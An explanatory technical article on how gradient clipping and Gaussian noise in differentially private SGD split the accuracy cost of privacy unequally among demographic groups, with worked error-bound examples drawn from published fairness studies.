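# How gradient clipping and noise divide the cost of privacy among demographic groups in DPSGD

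## Private training and what it can cost a group

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD) trains a machine learning model on personal data while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any one person. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction and amount by which that example would change the model. DPSGD cuts long gradients down to a fixed length (clipping) and adds random noise to their sum. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) note in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* that it is still the most common way to train neural networks privately. Clipping and noise make a model less accurate, and the loss can be far larger for one group in the data than for another.

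Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first reported that private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In a gender classifier for face images, for example, it widened the accuracy gap between white and black faces. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, repeated the earlier paper's experiment on handwritten digits, in which the training data had few images of the digit 8. Private training lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on the well-represented digit 2 and by about 68 on the 8. In the original experiment, which used a higher learning rate, accuracy on the 8 fell by only about 20 points.

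Xu and colleagues based their explanation on an analysis in *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) of how much of each person's data to include in a privately computed result. Xu and colleagues applied the analysis to gradients, first for a whole training batch and then for each group in the batch.

### The guarantee

Trained models can leak the data behind them. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper from which DPSGD in its present form comes, cite an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. Differential privacy limits such leaks by comparing two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. A randomised procedure M, which may be a whole training run, is differentially private if for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs

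Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small slack δ. Someone who sees only the output will therefore struggle to tell whether a given person was in the data. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so the model can learn nothing. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities may differ by about 11 per cent, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. The digit experiment of Xu and colleagues had ε = 6.55, which allows a factor of about 700. This is an upper bound over all datasets and outcomes, not an estimate of what a real attacker would gain, but it is a permissive one. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), analysts usually keep ε below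 1 for simple database statistics and relax it to 10 or less in deep learning.

The slack δ should be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva and colleagues justify this with a worst case in which each record has probability δ of producing an output that reveals it. An attacker then expects to expose δn records, and that number should be well under one.

The meaning of ε depends on what counts as a record and how much computation the ε covers. A record may be a single training example or everything that one user contributed. Protecting everything a user contributed is a much stronger guarantee when users contribute many examples. Privacy losses also accumulate. By the simplest composition rule, two procedures run on the same data with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a joint budget of ε₁ + ε₂. Training takes thousands of steps that each use the data, so the whole run has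 a larger budget than a single step. Processing outputs that are already private causes no further privacy loss, so it is enough to make the gradients private, because the model is only a function of them.

The inequality that defines differential privacy does not include accuracy, either for a group or for the population. A procedure can satisfy it for every individual and still make most of its errors on a few of them. Slides introducing the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, list this among the hazards of the technique because noise has a bigger impact on small groups.

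### Sensitivity and noise

To hide one record, the noise has to be about as large as the difference that one record can make. The sensitivity of a computed quantity f is the greatest such difference:

Δf = max |f(D) − f(D′)|,

where the maximum runs over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record, including pairs that nobody will ever collect. A count of records has sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes has infinite sensitivity, because the extra person could have any income at all. If the analyst first replaces every income above a cap T by T itself, the sensitivity of the sum falls to T.

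The Laplace mechanism adds noise whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/s), with the scale s = Δf/ε. A short calculation gives the guarantee. Take any output o. The density of reaching o from D, divided by the density of reaching it from D′, is

exp((|o − f(D′)| − |o − f(D)|)/s) ≤ exp(|f(D) − f(D′)|/s) ≤ exp(Δf/s) = e^ε.

Laplace noise requires no slack, so δ = 0. Its average absolute size equals its scale, which makes it convenient in proofs. Amin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both use it in their error analysis.

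DPSGD as people run it adds Gaussian noise. The classical formula, valid only for ε below 1, sets the standard deviation to

Δ₂f · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

and it always needs some δ above zero. For a single number this is a bad bargain. With sensitivity 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 and Gaussian noise one of about 9.7.

The advantage shifts to Gaussian noise for long vectors, because the two mechanisms measure sensitivity differently. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates (the ℓ1 norm), while Gaussian noise depends on the Euclidean length of the change (the ℓ2 norm, hence Δ₂). A vector of length 1 with k coordinates can have an ℓ1 norm as large as √k. The digit classifier of Xu and colleagues has about 431,000 parameters, so each of its gradients has that many coordinates. If we know only that a record changes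 the sum by a vector of length at most 1, Laplace noise at the same ε needs a standard deviation of roughly 1,860 in every coordinate, while Gaussian noise still needs 9.7.

### One step of DPSGD

Training starts from random parameters θ and repeats the following step. The person training the model chooses the clipping bound C, the noise multiplier σ and the learning rate η in advance.

1. Draw a random batch of about b examples from the dataset.
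2. For each example i in the batch, compute its own gradient g_i, the per-sample gradient.
3. Clip it: multiply g_i by min(1, C/|g_i|). A gradient no longer than C stays as it was; a longer one keeps its direction and shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by b, which gives the noisy average gradient G̃.
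7. Move the parameters against it: θ becomes θ − ηG̃.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and the batch holds two gradients, one of length 0.5 and the other of length 10. Clipping shortens the longer gradient to length 1, so its weight in the sum falls from twenty times that of the shorter one to twice. DPSGD applies the same C to every example and adds a single draw of noise to the batch, without using group membership in either step.

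DPSGD clips gradients because, as Abadi and colleagues write, there is "no a priori bound on the size of the gradients". In a linear model with squared error, for example, the gradient for an input x and target y is 2(θ·x − y)x, which can be arbitrarily large if the record is extreme enough. The sum of unclipped gradients therefore has infinite sensitivity, and no finite amount of noise can hide one record. Clipping limits each gradient's norm to C, so adding or removing an example changes the sum by at most C, and noise proportional to C is enough.

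Many people also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they can clip the batch average, which limits the length of the step but not one person's share in it. Privacy requires limiting that share, so DPSGD clips each gradient before summing them.

Private training requires some limit on each example's influence, though not necessarily gradient clipping. For some simple models, capping the size of the inputs also caps the gradients, but this distorts the data instead. Adding noise only to the finished parameters doesn't avoid the problem either. Abadi and colleagues point out that there is no useful, tight description of how a neural network's final parameters depend on one training example, and that noise set for the worst case would ruin the model. Every user of DPSGD therefore has to choose a clipping limit C, and lowering it reduces the noise but distorts more gradients.

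The total budget comes from tracking the privacy loss at each step. Abadi and colleagues introduced a much tighter way to do this, the moments accountant. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4, batches of 1 per cent of the data and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gave ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general composition theorem of the time gave ε ≈ 9.34 for the same training. Both figures already allow for the random batches, which help because a record that is usually absent from a step leaks less through it. The moments accountant gives a lower figure because it is fitted to the Gaussian noise that DPSGD adds, whereas the general theorem covers noise of any kind. The 6.55 in the digit experiment is also a total, covering some 12,800 steps with σ = 0.8 and C = 1. The ε in the error analysis of Xu and colleagues is the budget of one step, so 6.55 cannot be used in its place.

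### Unfair models and unfair costs

Most research on fairness in machine learning compares a single model's results across groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires the model to give positive predictions at the same rate in each group, and equalised odds requires its true positive and false positive rates to be the same across groups. In *SoK*, a survey of private learning and unfairness, Yao and Juarez (2025) express all such criteria as a difference between two groups in some measure of the model's performance.

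The cost of privacy for a group is the change from a model trained without privacy to one trained with DPSGD on the same data. Xu and colleagues compare this change across groups, which they call cross-model fairness, and regard the cost as fair when it is equal for all groups. The groups may be men and women or, as in the digit experiment, the classes the model has to tell apart.

For accuracy, simple arithmetic connects the two questions. If group A starts with a lead over group B, then

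lead with privacy = lead without privacy − (A's accuracy drop − B's accuracy drop).

Xu and colleagues trained an income classifier on Dutch census data with almost equal numbers of men and women. Without privacy, its accuracy was 80.1 per cent for men and 77.4 per cent for women, a gap of 2.7 points. DPSGD lowered accuracy by 15.3 points for men and 4.7 for women, leaving women 8 points ahead. If men had lost 2.7 points more than women, the private model would have been equally accurate for both, even though privacy had reduced accuracy more for men. Equal losses would have left the original gap unchanged. For this reason, Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), who propose a way to make the losses less unequal in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, warn that a model trained with their method still needs its own fairness check.

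### Three measures of a group's cost

Researchers measure what group k loses in three ways.

**Gradient error** is the expected distance E|G̃^k − G^k| in one training step, where G^k is the average gradient of the group's examples in the batch and G̃^k is the average after clipping those gradients and adding the noise. Xu and colleagues bound this error.

A group's **excess loss**, usually called "excessive risk" in the literature, is its expected loss under the trained private model minus its loss under the trained non-private one. Loss is the penalty that training tries to make small. The expectation is over the randomness of private training, and experimenters estimate it from a handful of runs; Esipova and colleagues use five.

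A group's **accuracy drop** is the non-private model's accuracy on that group minus the private model's expected accuracy on it. The 7 and 68 points in the digit experiment are accuracy drops.

Accuracy and loss can give different pictures of how much private training harms a group. Accuracy depends only on whether the model's answer is correct, while the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. In a two-way choice, if that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.55, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.60 but the answer is still right. If it falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the loss rises by only 0.20 but the answer is now wrong. A group of easy cases can therefore have a large excess loss with no drop in accuracy, while a group of borderline cases can have a large drop in accuracy with little excess loss.

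It happens in real experiments as well. Xu and colleagues tried a simple remedy on the digits, weighting each class in inverse proportion to its size. Digits 2 and 8 then both lost 15.1 points of accuracy, a perfectly equal cost. But at the end of training the average loss was 3.08 on the 2s and 1.89 on the 8s, against 0.04 for each without privacy, so by this measure the common digit had paid more. (The accuracies are from test images and the losses from training, which makes the comparison a little loose.)

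The choice of measure can change which method looks fairer. In a similar digit experiment, Esipova and colleagues compared separate clipping bounds for each group with a method that scales all gradients by a common factor. With separate bounds, the difference between the 2 and the 8 was larger in accuracy drop (16.4 points against 14.8) but smaller in excess loss (0.56 against 0.71). Given the variation between runs, only the loss figures are far enough apart to distinguish the methods. The choice of measure also mattered on the Adult dataset of US census records, where Demelius and colleagues found that DPSGD widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

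Gradient error is the measure furthest from what a person in the group would notice, because it describes a single training step and the harm comes from the finished model. Adding up the excess loss estimated at each step does not give the final excess loss. Esipova and colleagues explain that each estimate compares private and non-private updates from the same point in training, whereas the final figure compares two models that have followed different paths from the start.

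## The error bound for a batch and for one group

The formula that bounds a group's gradient error comes from a more general problem. Amin and colleagues suppose that n people each contribute one non-negative number, x₁ to xₙ, and ask how an analyst can publish the sum privately with the smallest expected error. They don't consider groups, but they mention sums of gradients as one application.

### A capped sum

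As in the income example, the analyst caps every number at T, so the sum has a sensitivity of T. The analyst then adds Laplace noise of scale T/ε, where ε is the privacy budget for this one sum or, with gradients, for one training step.

The published figure is wrong for two reasons. The cap takes x_i − T away from every number above T, so the capped sum falls short of the true one by

a = Σ max(0, x_i − T).

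The noise Z then moves the result up or down by an average of s = T/ε. The total error is |Z − a|, which is never more than |Z| + a. Hence

expected error ≤ T/ε + Σ max(0, x_i − T).

The first term is the noise error and the second is the clipping bias. A higher cap increases the first and reduces the second.

The ten numbers 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 3 and 5 sum to 14. Later they will be the gradient norms of a small training batch. Capping each number at 1 reduces the sum to 7.8, so the bias is 6.2, nearly all of it from the 3 and the 5. At ε = 0.4 the noise error is 2.5, so the expected error is at most 8.7.

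Amin and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that the true error is at least half the bound. Because the noise averages zero, the result is too low by a on average, so the mean absolute error is at least a. It is also at least s, because Laplace noise has its median at zero and shifting it away from there only increases its mean absolute size. The error is therefore at least the average of the two, (a + s)/2.

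For Laplace noise we can also work out the error exactly. |Z − a| equals a − Z, plus an extra 2(Z − a) in those cases where Z is larger than a. The first part averages a and the extra part averages s·exp(−a/s), so

expected error = a + s·exp(−a/s).

For the ten numbers this gives an exact error of 6.41, against a bound of 8.7. The exact error is always at least 68 per cent of the bound, and the ratio is lowest when a is about 1.15 times s. The bound is therefore a fair guide to the size of the error, but a poorer guide to how much of the error comes from each source, as the two-group example below shows.

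### The best cap

If the analyst raises the cap T by a small amount h, the noise error grows by h/ε. Clipping removes h less from every number above the cap, so the bias shrinks by h times the count of such numbers. Raising the cap therefore lowers the bound as long as more than 1/ε numbers lie above it. The bound is lowest when T equals the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest number, where the brackets mean rounding up.

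In the example, 1/ε is 2.5, so the best cap is the third largest number, 1.2. This cap lowers the bound from 8.7 to 8.6. Raising it further would reduce the clipping of only the 3 and the 5, and two numbers are too few to justify the extra noise.

The best cap does not depend on how far those two numbers lie above it. If the 5 were 5,000, the best cap would still be 1.2, although the error would be much larger. The number of values to cut depends only on ε, so the share to cut shrinks as the dataset grows. The best cap is the (1 − 1/(nε))-quantile of the data.

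For DPSGD, Abadi and colleagues instead advised setting C at the median length of the unclipped gradients, which clips half of them whatever the budget. In a batch of 256, the median would be the best cap for a sum of numbers only if 1/ε were about 128, a one-step budget of roughly 0.008.

Amin and colleagues illustrated the difference with MovieLens 20M, a dataset of 20 million film ratings by 138,000 users. The task was to publish the total number of ratings, with a cap on how many each user could add to it. They compared their own rule with caps at the median and the 95th percentile, averaging over 1,000 runs at privacy budgets (ε) from about 0.00001 to 0.01. Each fixed quantile did as well as the rule at one budget and much worse at others. At larger budgets, the cap discarded too many ratings, a loss that weaker privacy could not reduce, and at smaller budgets the noise was too large.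 According to the formula, the median should do best at ε ≈ 0.000014, because 69,000 users lie above it, and the 95th percentile at about 0.00014. Both budgets are far below those in common use. At ε = 0.1, the rule would set the cap at the tenth-largest of the 138,000 users' rating counts.

The best cap depends on the data, so the analyst has to estimate it privately too. In *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, Rameshwar and Tandon (2025) object that the 2019 analysis leaves out the error of that estimate. They derive a different clipping rule that is optimal for the worst possible dataset and was much more accurate in their simulations. However, their rule requires a known upper limit on the data, which gradients don't have.

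Amin and colleagues use the capped sum as an opening example. Their main theorem concerns learning from users who may each supply many training examples, of which the analyst keeps at most τ per user. The choice of τ again trades bias against noise. The bias disappears if all users' data come from the same distribution, because then it doesn't matter whose examples the analyst drops, but it can be serious if heavy contributors' data differ from everyone else's. When individual users supply a fixed share of the data, no choice of τ removes both errors, and Amin and colleagues conclude that collecting more data does not solve the problem. They suspect that no other method would either, but leave the question open.

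The quantile rule applies to sums of numbers, but gradients are vectors. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (Joseph and Kulesza, 2026) shows that the best clipping bound for vectors also depends on their directions. Clipping causes more error when the vectors longer than the bound point the same way, because the pieces it removes add up instead of partly canceling. To account for this, Joseph and Kulesza scale each vector longer than the bound to length 1, add the scaled vectors, and measure the length of the sum. For positive numbers, this length equals the number of values above the bound, because they all point the same way.

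They tested their method on ten datasets, most of them records of online behaviour. The best bound was at the 99th percentile of vector lengths for Reddit comments, at the 8th for Twitch viewing, and below nearly all the lengths for Foursquare check-ins. Clipping at the 99th percentile gave almost the smallest possible squared error on Reddit, but 137 times the smallest possible on Foursquare. Their method's error was at most 1.32 times the smallest possible on every dataset. They have not tried it on DPSGD, because the most accurate gradient sum does not necessarily give the best training.

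### The bound for one group

Xu and colleagues apply the analysis of the capped sum to a training batch. The numbers become per-sample gradients, the cap becomes the clipping bound C, and because DPSGD uses the average gradient, they divide everything by the batch size b. The expected error of the batch gradient is then at most

(1/b)(C/ε) + (1/b) Σ max(0, |g_i| − C).

For group k, Xu and colleagues repeat the calculation with only the b^k examples in the batch that belong to the group. They add up the group's clipped gradients, add Laplace noise of scale C/ε, and divide by b^k to get the private average G̃^k. DPSGD itself never draws noise separately for a group. G^k is the group's true average gradient, and Ḡ^k is its average after clipping but before noise. The derivation has three steps.

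1. The distance from G̃^k to G^k is at most the distance from G̃^k to Ḡ^k plus the distance from Ḡ^k to G^k. This separates the noise from the clipping.
2. The first distance is the noise divided by b^k. If we treat the gradient as a single number, its mean is (1/b^k)(C/ε).
3. Clipping shortens a gradient along its own direction, by |g_i^k| − C if it is longer than C and by nothing otherwise. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the second distance is at most the total of these cuts divided by b^k.

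Together they give the group bound:

E|G̃^k − G^k| ≤ (1/b^k)(C/ε) + (1/b^k) Σ max(0, |g_i^k| − C).

Once C and ε are fixed, the noise term depends only on how many members of the group are in the batch. If one group has a quarter as many members in the batch as another, its noise error is four times as large, regardless of their gradients.

The clipping term is also divided by b^k, but it does not grow just because a group is small, since a smaller group also has fewer terms in the sum. If m^k members have gradients longer than C, the term equals the clipped share of the group, m^k/b^k, times the average amount by which those gradients exceed C. Adding a second copy of every member to the batch would halve the noise term and leave the clipping term unchanged.

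In the digit experiment, the training set of 54,649 images had 5,958 images of a 2 and only 500 of an 8, so a batch of 256 contained on average about 28 of the 2s and 2.3 of the 8s. By the group bound, the noise error of the 8s was about 12 times that of the 2s. But under DPSGD the average gradient norm of the 8s rose above 100, while C was 1, so their clipping term was above 99. Their noise term, 1/(2.3ε), is smaller than that at any one-step budget ε above about 0.004, so at those budgets clipping makes up most of the bound for the 8s.

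Xu and colleagues similarly call the large average gradient norm the direct cause of the unequal cost, and treat small group size as one of several possible reasons for that large norm. The 8s contribute little to each step, so the model learns them slowly and their gradients stay large. Group size can therefore affect the clipping term over the course of training, though it has no effect on that term within a single step.

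### Two groups in one batch

In this example, the ten numbers are the gradient norms of a batch with two groups. Group A has eight members, with norms 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Group B has two, with norms 3 and 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat the gradients as non-negative numbers, as if they all pointed the same way. C is 1 and ε is 0.4 for the step, so the noise has scale 2.5 before we divide by the group size.

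| Group | Members | Noise error | Clipping bias | Error bound | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.3125 | 0.025 | 0.3375 | 0.31 |
| B | 2 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 4.25 | 3.11 |

Only one member of A has a gradient longer than 1, and clipping cuts it by 0.2, an average of 0.025 over eight people. In B, clipping removes 2 from one gradient and 4 from the other. B's bound is almost 13 times A's, partly because B's gradients were larger to begin with. As a share of each group's average gradient (0.75 for A, 4 for B), the exact error is 42 per cent for A and 78 per cent for B.

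The exact expected errors come from the formula for the capped sum, with both a and s divided by the group size. For B, this gives 3 + 1.25·exp(−3/1.25), or about 3.11. Removing the noise would reduce this error only to 3, even though noise accounts for 1.25 of B's bound of 4.25. Clipping leaves B's average 3 too low, and noise is as likely to raise it towards the true value as to lower it further. Noise adds to the expected error only through draws large enough to overshoot the true average, which are about 4.5 per cent of draws here.

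In group A, noise dominates. Noise alone would cause an error of 0.3125, and clipping raises this to about 0.3135, an increase of 0.001, while the bound allows for an increase of 0.025. In each group, the smaller source of error adds very little to the total. Someone who wants to reduce B's error in this batch should therefore look at clipping first, even though B's noise error is four times A's.

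### The best clipping bound for each group

The argument about the best cap also applies to a single group. Raising C by h adds h/ε to the noise and restores h for each member whose gradient is longer than C. Dividing both amounts by b^k does not change which is larger. The group's error bound is therefore smallest when C is the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest gradient norm in the group, which Xu and colleagues write as the (1 − 1/(b^kε))-quantile.

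For group A the third largest norm is 0.8, a little below the 1.2 that is best for the whole batch. Group B has only two members, so it has no third largest norm, and the quantile formula gives a meaningless −0.25. The reasoning behind the formula still applies, though. Raising C by h adds 2.5h of noise for B and restores at most 2h of its gradient, so the bound is lowest at C = 0. Rameshwar and Tandon make the same exception in their own rule, setting the threshold to zero when there are too few users.

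The table shows the errors for several values of C, each as an average over the batch or group in question.

| | C = 0 | C = 0.8 | C = 1 | C = 1.2 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, error bound | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.87 | **0.86** | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| A, error bound | 0.75 | **0.33** | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 1.56 |
| B, error bound | **4.00** | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.30 | 4.75 | 6.25 |
| B, exact error | 4.00 | 3.24 | 3.11 | **3.03** | 3.87 | 6.25 |

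Group B's best clipping bound is below the common C = 1, so by this measure B would gain from more clipping, even though it is a small group with long gradients. The remedy proposed by Xu and colleagues instead gives a larger clipping bound to groups that lose more to clipping. They also argue that a common C lies closer to the best value for the group with small gradients. That holds in this example, where C is 0.2 away from A's best value and 1 away from B's.

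A clipping bound of zero removes the noise but also the gradients, so B's estimated gradient is always zero, its error equals its true average, and the model learns nothing from B. This result shows a weakness in the error bound as a guide to choosing C for very small groups. The exact error confirms this, since for B it is lowest at a C of about 1.45, where it is 2.99, compared with 4 at a C of zero. For A, the exact error is lowest at a C of about 0.65. The small group therefore does benefit from a larger C than the large group here, although that C is still far below B's gradient norms of 3 and 5.

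B's higher value, however, comes from its long gradients, and its small size lowers that value. To separate the two effects, we can add copies of each member, which makes the group larger but leaves the norms unchanged. The C that minimises the error bound for B then rises from 0 with two members to 3 with four and 5 with six. For A, it rises from 0.8 to 1.0 when the group doubles and to 1.2 when it triples. The C that minimises B's exact error also rises, from 1.45 to about 2.7 with four members. A larger group divides the same amount of noise among more members, so its error is lowest at a higher C. A small group may still need a larger C if its gradients are long and it has enough members to share the noise.

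Groups this small are common. With an average of 2.3 images of an 8 per batch, the quantile rule would typically give that digit a positive C only if the one-step budget were above about 0.43. For the 2s, with 28 images per batch, the budget would only have to be above about 0.04.

### When the larger group has the larger gradients

In the batch so far, B is both the smaller group and the one with longer gradients, so both terms of the bound are larger for B. To separate the effects of group size and gradient length, we can instead give four of A's eight members gradients of length 3 and the other four gradients of length 5, and give B's two members gradients of length 0.8 and 1.2.

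At C = 1 the noise errors are still 0.3125 for A and 1.25 for B, since the group sizes have not changed. The clipping bias is now 3.0 for A and 0.1 for B. The bound is 3.31 for A and 1.35 for B, and the exact errors are 3.00 and 1.25, so the majority group, A, now has the larger error.

Xu and colleagues found a real case of this when they trained an income classifier on the Adult census data. Men outnumbered women by 30,527 to 14,695, but the average gradient norm under DPSGD was much higher for men. Men's accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points and women's by 2.8, although women would have had the larger drop if only group size mattered.

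Xu and colleagues conclude that, under the same clipping bound, the group with large gradients has the larger cost of privacy, but their bound does not support this for every C. Suppose we set C to the best value for the whole batch. The third largest of the ten norms is now 5, so C is 5 and clipping changes no gradients. Only the noise error remains, and it is 1.56 for A and 6.25 for B, whose true average gradient is 1.0. B has the small gradients, yet its error is four times A's, purely because it has fewer examples. The two groups' error bounds are equal when C is about 2.06. A has the higher bound below that value, and B has the higher bound above it.

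## What the group bound assumes and where it fails

Xu and colleagues conclude that the group with larger gradients loses more. This failed in the last example because C was too high for any gradient to be clipped. Even at lower values of C, they treat all gradients as pointing in the same direction, each group as having its own noise, and training as lasting one step.

### Gradients that cancel

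In a group of two whose gradients are +3 and −3, with C = 1, clipping removes a length of 2 from each gradient, so the clipping term of the bound is (2 + 2)/2 = 2. But the average gradient is zero before and after clipping, so the true clipping bias is zero. With a one-step ε of 0.4, the group's bound is 3.25 and its actual error is 1.25, all of it noise. The bound still holds as an upper limit, but the lower limit of half the bound fails. Amin and colleagues state that lower limit only for non-negative numbers, although Xu and colleagues repeat it for each group's gradients.

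Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, build a small training problem around the same two gradients. The model is a single number x, and its loss is the average of ½(x + 3)² and ½(x − 3)². The loss is lowest at x = 0, where the gradients are +3 and −3. From x = −2 to x = 2, the gradients have opposite signs and lengths of at least 1, so clipping turns them into +1 and −1, which cancel. The true average gradient is x, so the clipping bias is |x|, which ranges from 0 to 2, while the formula gives 2 throughout. Without noise, a model that starts at x = 2 stays there, with a loss of 6.5 instead of the minimum, 4.5.

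If the two examples belong to different groups, each group's gradient has an error of 2 at x = 0, as the bound predicts, but the step is the same as it would be without clipping. A group can therefore have a large gradient error in a step that does it no harm.

Chen and colleagues also give an example in which two training examples pull x towards −3 and one pulls it towards 9. The best x is 1, where the gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping at C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, so their average is 1/3 instead of zero and training moves x away from the best value. Continuing the calculation, we find that x settles at −2.5. If the pair is the majority group and the single example is the minority, the majority's loss falls from 8 to about 0.1 and the minority's rises from 32 to about 66. The conclusion of Xu and colleagues is correct in this case, and the majority even gains from clipping.

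Chen and colleagues prove that if per-sample gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, the expected clipped step never points toward higher loss. How strongly it points toward lower loss depends on the share of gradients within C/4 of the average. In the symmetric example, none are that close, so training can stall. To test whether real gradients are symmetric, the researchers trained private image classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and projected the gradients onto random planes. The gradients were lopsided before training and became more symmetric during it. Chen and colleagues offer this as the reason DPSGD often works with a small C.

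This is weaker evidence about groups, because the projections pooled all the examples. In the digit experiment of Xu and colleagues, fewer than 1 per cent of the training images were 8s, so the gradients as a whole could look symmetric even if every 8 lay on one side. Chen and colleagues do prove a result for mixtures, which could describe a population of several groups. If each group's gradients spread evenly in all directions around the group's own average, and no group's average points against the overall gradient, then following the clipped gradient still lowers the overall loss. In their guarantee, each group counts for at most ¾C, however long its average gradient is, so a step can reduce the population's loss while giving little weight to the group that most needs the update.

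There is a lower limit on clipping bias that does not depend on how gradients point within a group. The clipped average can't be longer than C, so if the true average gradient has length |G^k|, then

clipping bias ≥ |G^k| − C.

Xu and colleagues' argument is therefore much safer for a group whose average gradient is long than for one whose individual gradients are long. Their experiments report an "average gradient norm" for each group, which could mean either the average of the individual lengths or the length of the average gradient. On the census data it seems to mean the length of the average. For men in the Adult data, the reported norm without privacy is 0.08, although the model misclassified about 24 per cent of them. The model is a logistic regression, in which a person's gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y is the true label (0 or 1) and x is the list of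 attributes. For a misclassified person, |p − y| is at least 0.5, and x has a length of at least 1 because everyone has a 1 in some category. The misclassified men alone should therefore bring the average of the individual lengths to at least about 0.12. The length of the average can be smaller. All attributes lie between 0 and 1, so the gradients of people with high incomes and people with low incomes have opposite signs and partly cancel.

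If the digit figures use the same measure, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of about 100 under DPSGD, so clipping at C = 1 caused an error of at least 99, whatever the directions of the individual gradients. For men in the Adult data, the average gradient under DPSGD had a length of 0.41, which is less than the C of 0.5 used there, so the lower limit on the error is uninformative for them.

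### One draw of noise for every group

DPSGD draws noise once for the whole batch, yet the group bound contains a separate noise term for each group. Xu and colleagues write that the noise has a random direction and favours no group in expectation. This seems to conflict with the noise error being 12 times as large for the 8s as for the 2s.

The two statements agree if we read the noise term as a measure of how well an observer could recover a group's own gradient from the noisy sum. An observer who knows the clipped gradients of every other group can subtract them, which leaves the clipped sum for group k plus all of the noise. Dividing by b^k gives G̃^k, with a noise error of C/(εb^k). In the two-group batch, the noise has an average absolute size of 2.5 before division. Group A's eight clipped gradients can add up to at most 8 and group B's two to at most 2, so the noise hides B's contribution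 much more easily. Xu and colleagues describe the digit experiment similarly, saying that noise about as large as the update kept the clipped gradients of the 8s from changing the relevant parts of the model enough.

DPSGD updates the model with the batch gradient, in which the noise is divided by the batch size b. For the 8s, the noise term in the group bound is about 110 times the noise in this update. We also cannot add the group estimates together as if each had its own noise, because ten independent draws, one for each digit, would add up to about 3.2 times as much noise as DPSGD uses.

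Some methods add noise to each group separately. The method in *FairDP* (2025) trains a model for each group, adds noise to each group's gradient, and gradually combines the models. In such a method, each group's noise term corresponds to noise added during training. In DPSGD, the effect of the shared noise on a group depends on how sharply the group's loss curves, which the bound leaves out. The bound does show that a smaller group's contribution is harder to detect amid the noise.

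### Noise in 431,000 dimensions

The bound uses C/ε, the average absolute size of Laplace noise, but DPSGD adds Gaussian noise. For a single number the difference matters little, because C/ε can be replaced with about 0.8σC, the average absolute size of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC.

For a vector with d coordinates, the noise is much larger than C/ε under either distribution. Clipping limits only the Euclidean length of a gradient, so Laplace noise needs a scale of C√d/ε in every coordinate, and the whole noise vector is about √2·dC/ε long. For the digit classifier, which has 431,000 parameters, that length is about 610,000 times the C/ε in the bound.

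Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate has a length of about σC√d. With σ = 0.8, C = 1 and a batch of 256, the noise in the average gradient has length

0.8 × √431,000 / 256 ≈ 2.05.

The clipped average gradient has a norm of at most 1, so the norm of the noise is at least twice as large in every step. In *AdaDPIGU*, Zhang and Xie (2025) attribute the poor performance of private training on high-dimensional models to the growth of noise with dimension.

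Over the whole vector, the group noise error is about 19 for the 2s and 225 for the 8s. The reported gradient norms suggest that the clipping bias at the end of training was at most about 15 for the 2s and 101 for the 8s. Noise is therefore the larger error for both digits, whereas in the scalar formula clipping was the larger part of the 8s' bound except at very small one-step budgets.

The rule for choosing the best clipping bound C also fails for large models. Raising C by h adds σ√d·h to the length of the noise in the summed gradient and reduces the clipping term by h for each gradient whose norm is above C. For the digit classifier, σ√d is about 525 but the batch has only 256 gradients, so raising C always adds more to the noise term than it takes off the clipping term. The group bound is therefore lowest at C = 0, where the model learns nothing. The census models were much smaller.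 With 40 attributes and σ = 1, σ√d is about 6.3, so the rule would set C at the seventh-largest of the 256 gradient norms. The noise in the average gradient is about 2.5 per cent as long as C, so dimension makes little difference to training.

The digit classifier reached 88 per cent accuracy overall, even though the noise had a larger norm than the gradient at every step. One reason is that the noise is spread over 431,000 coordinates. Its standard deviation along any single direction fixed before the noise is drawn, including the direction of the clipped average, is only σC/b, or about 0.003. Nearly all of the noise moves the model perpendicular to the clipped average, which does little harm as long as the loss is fairly flat in those directions.

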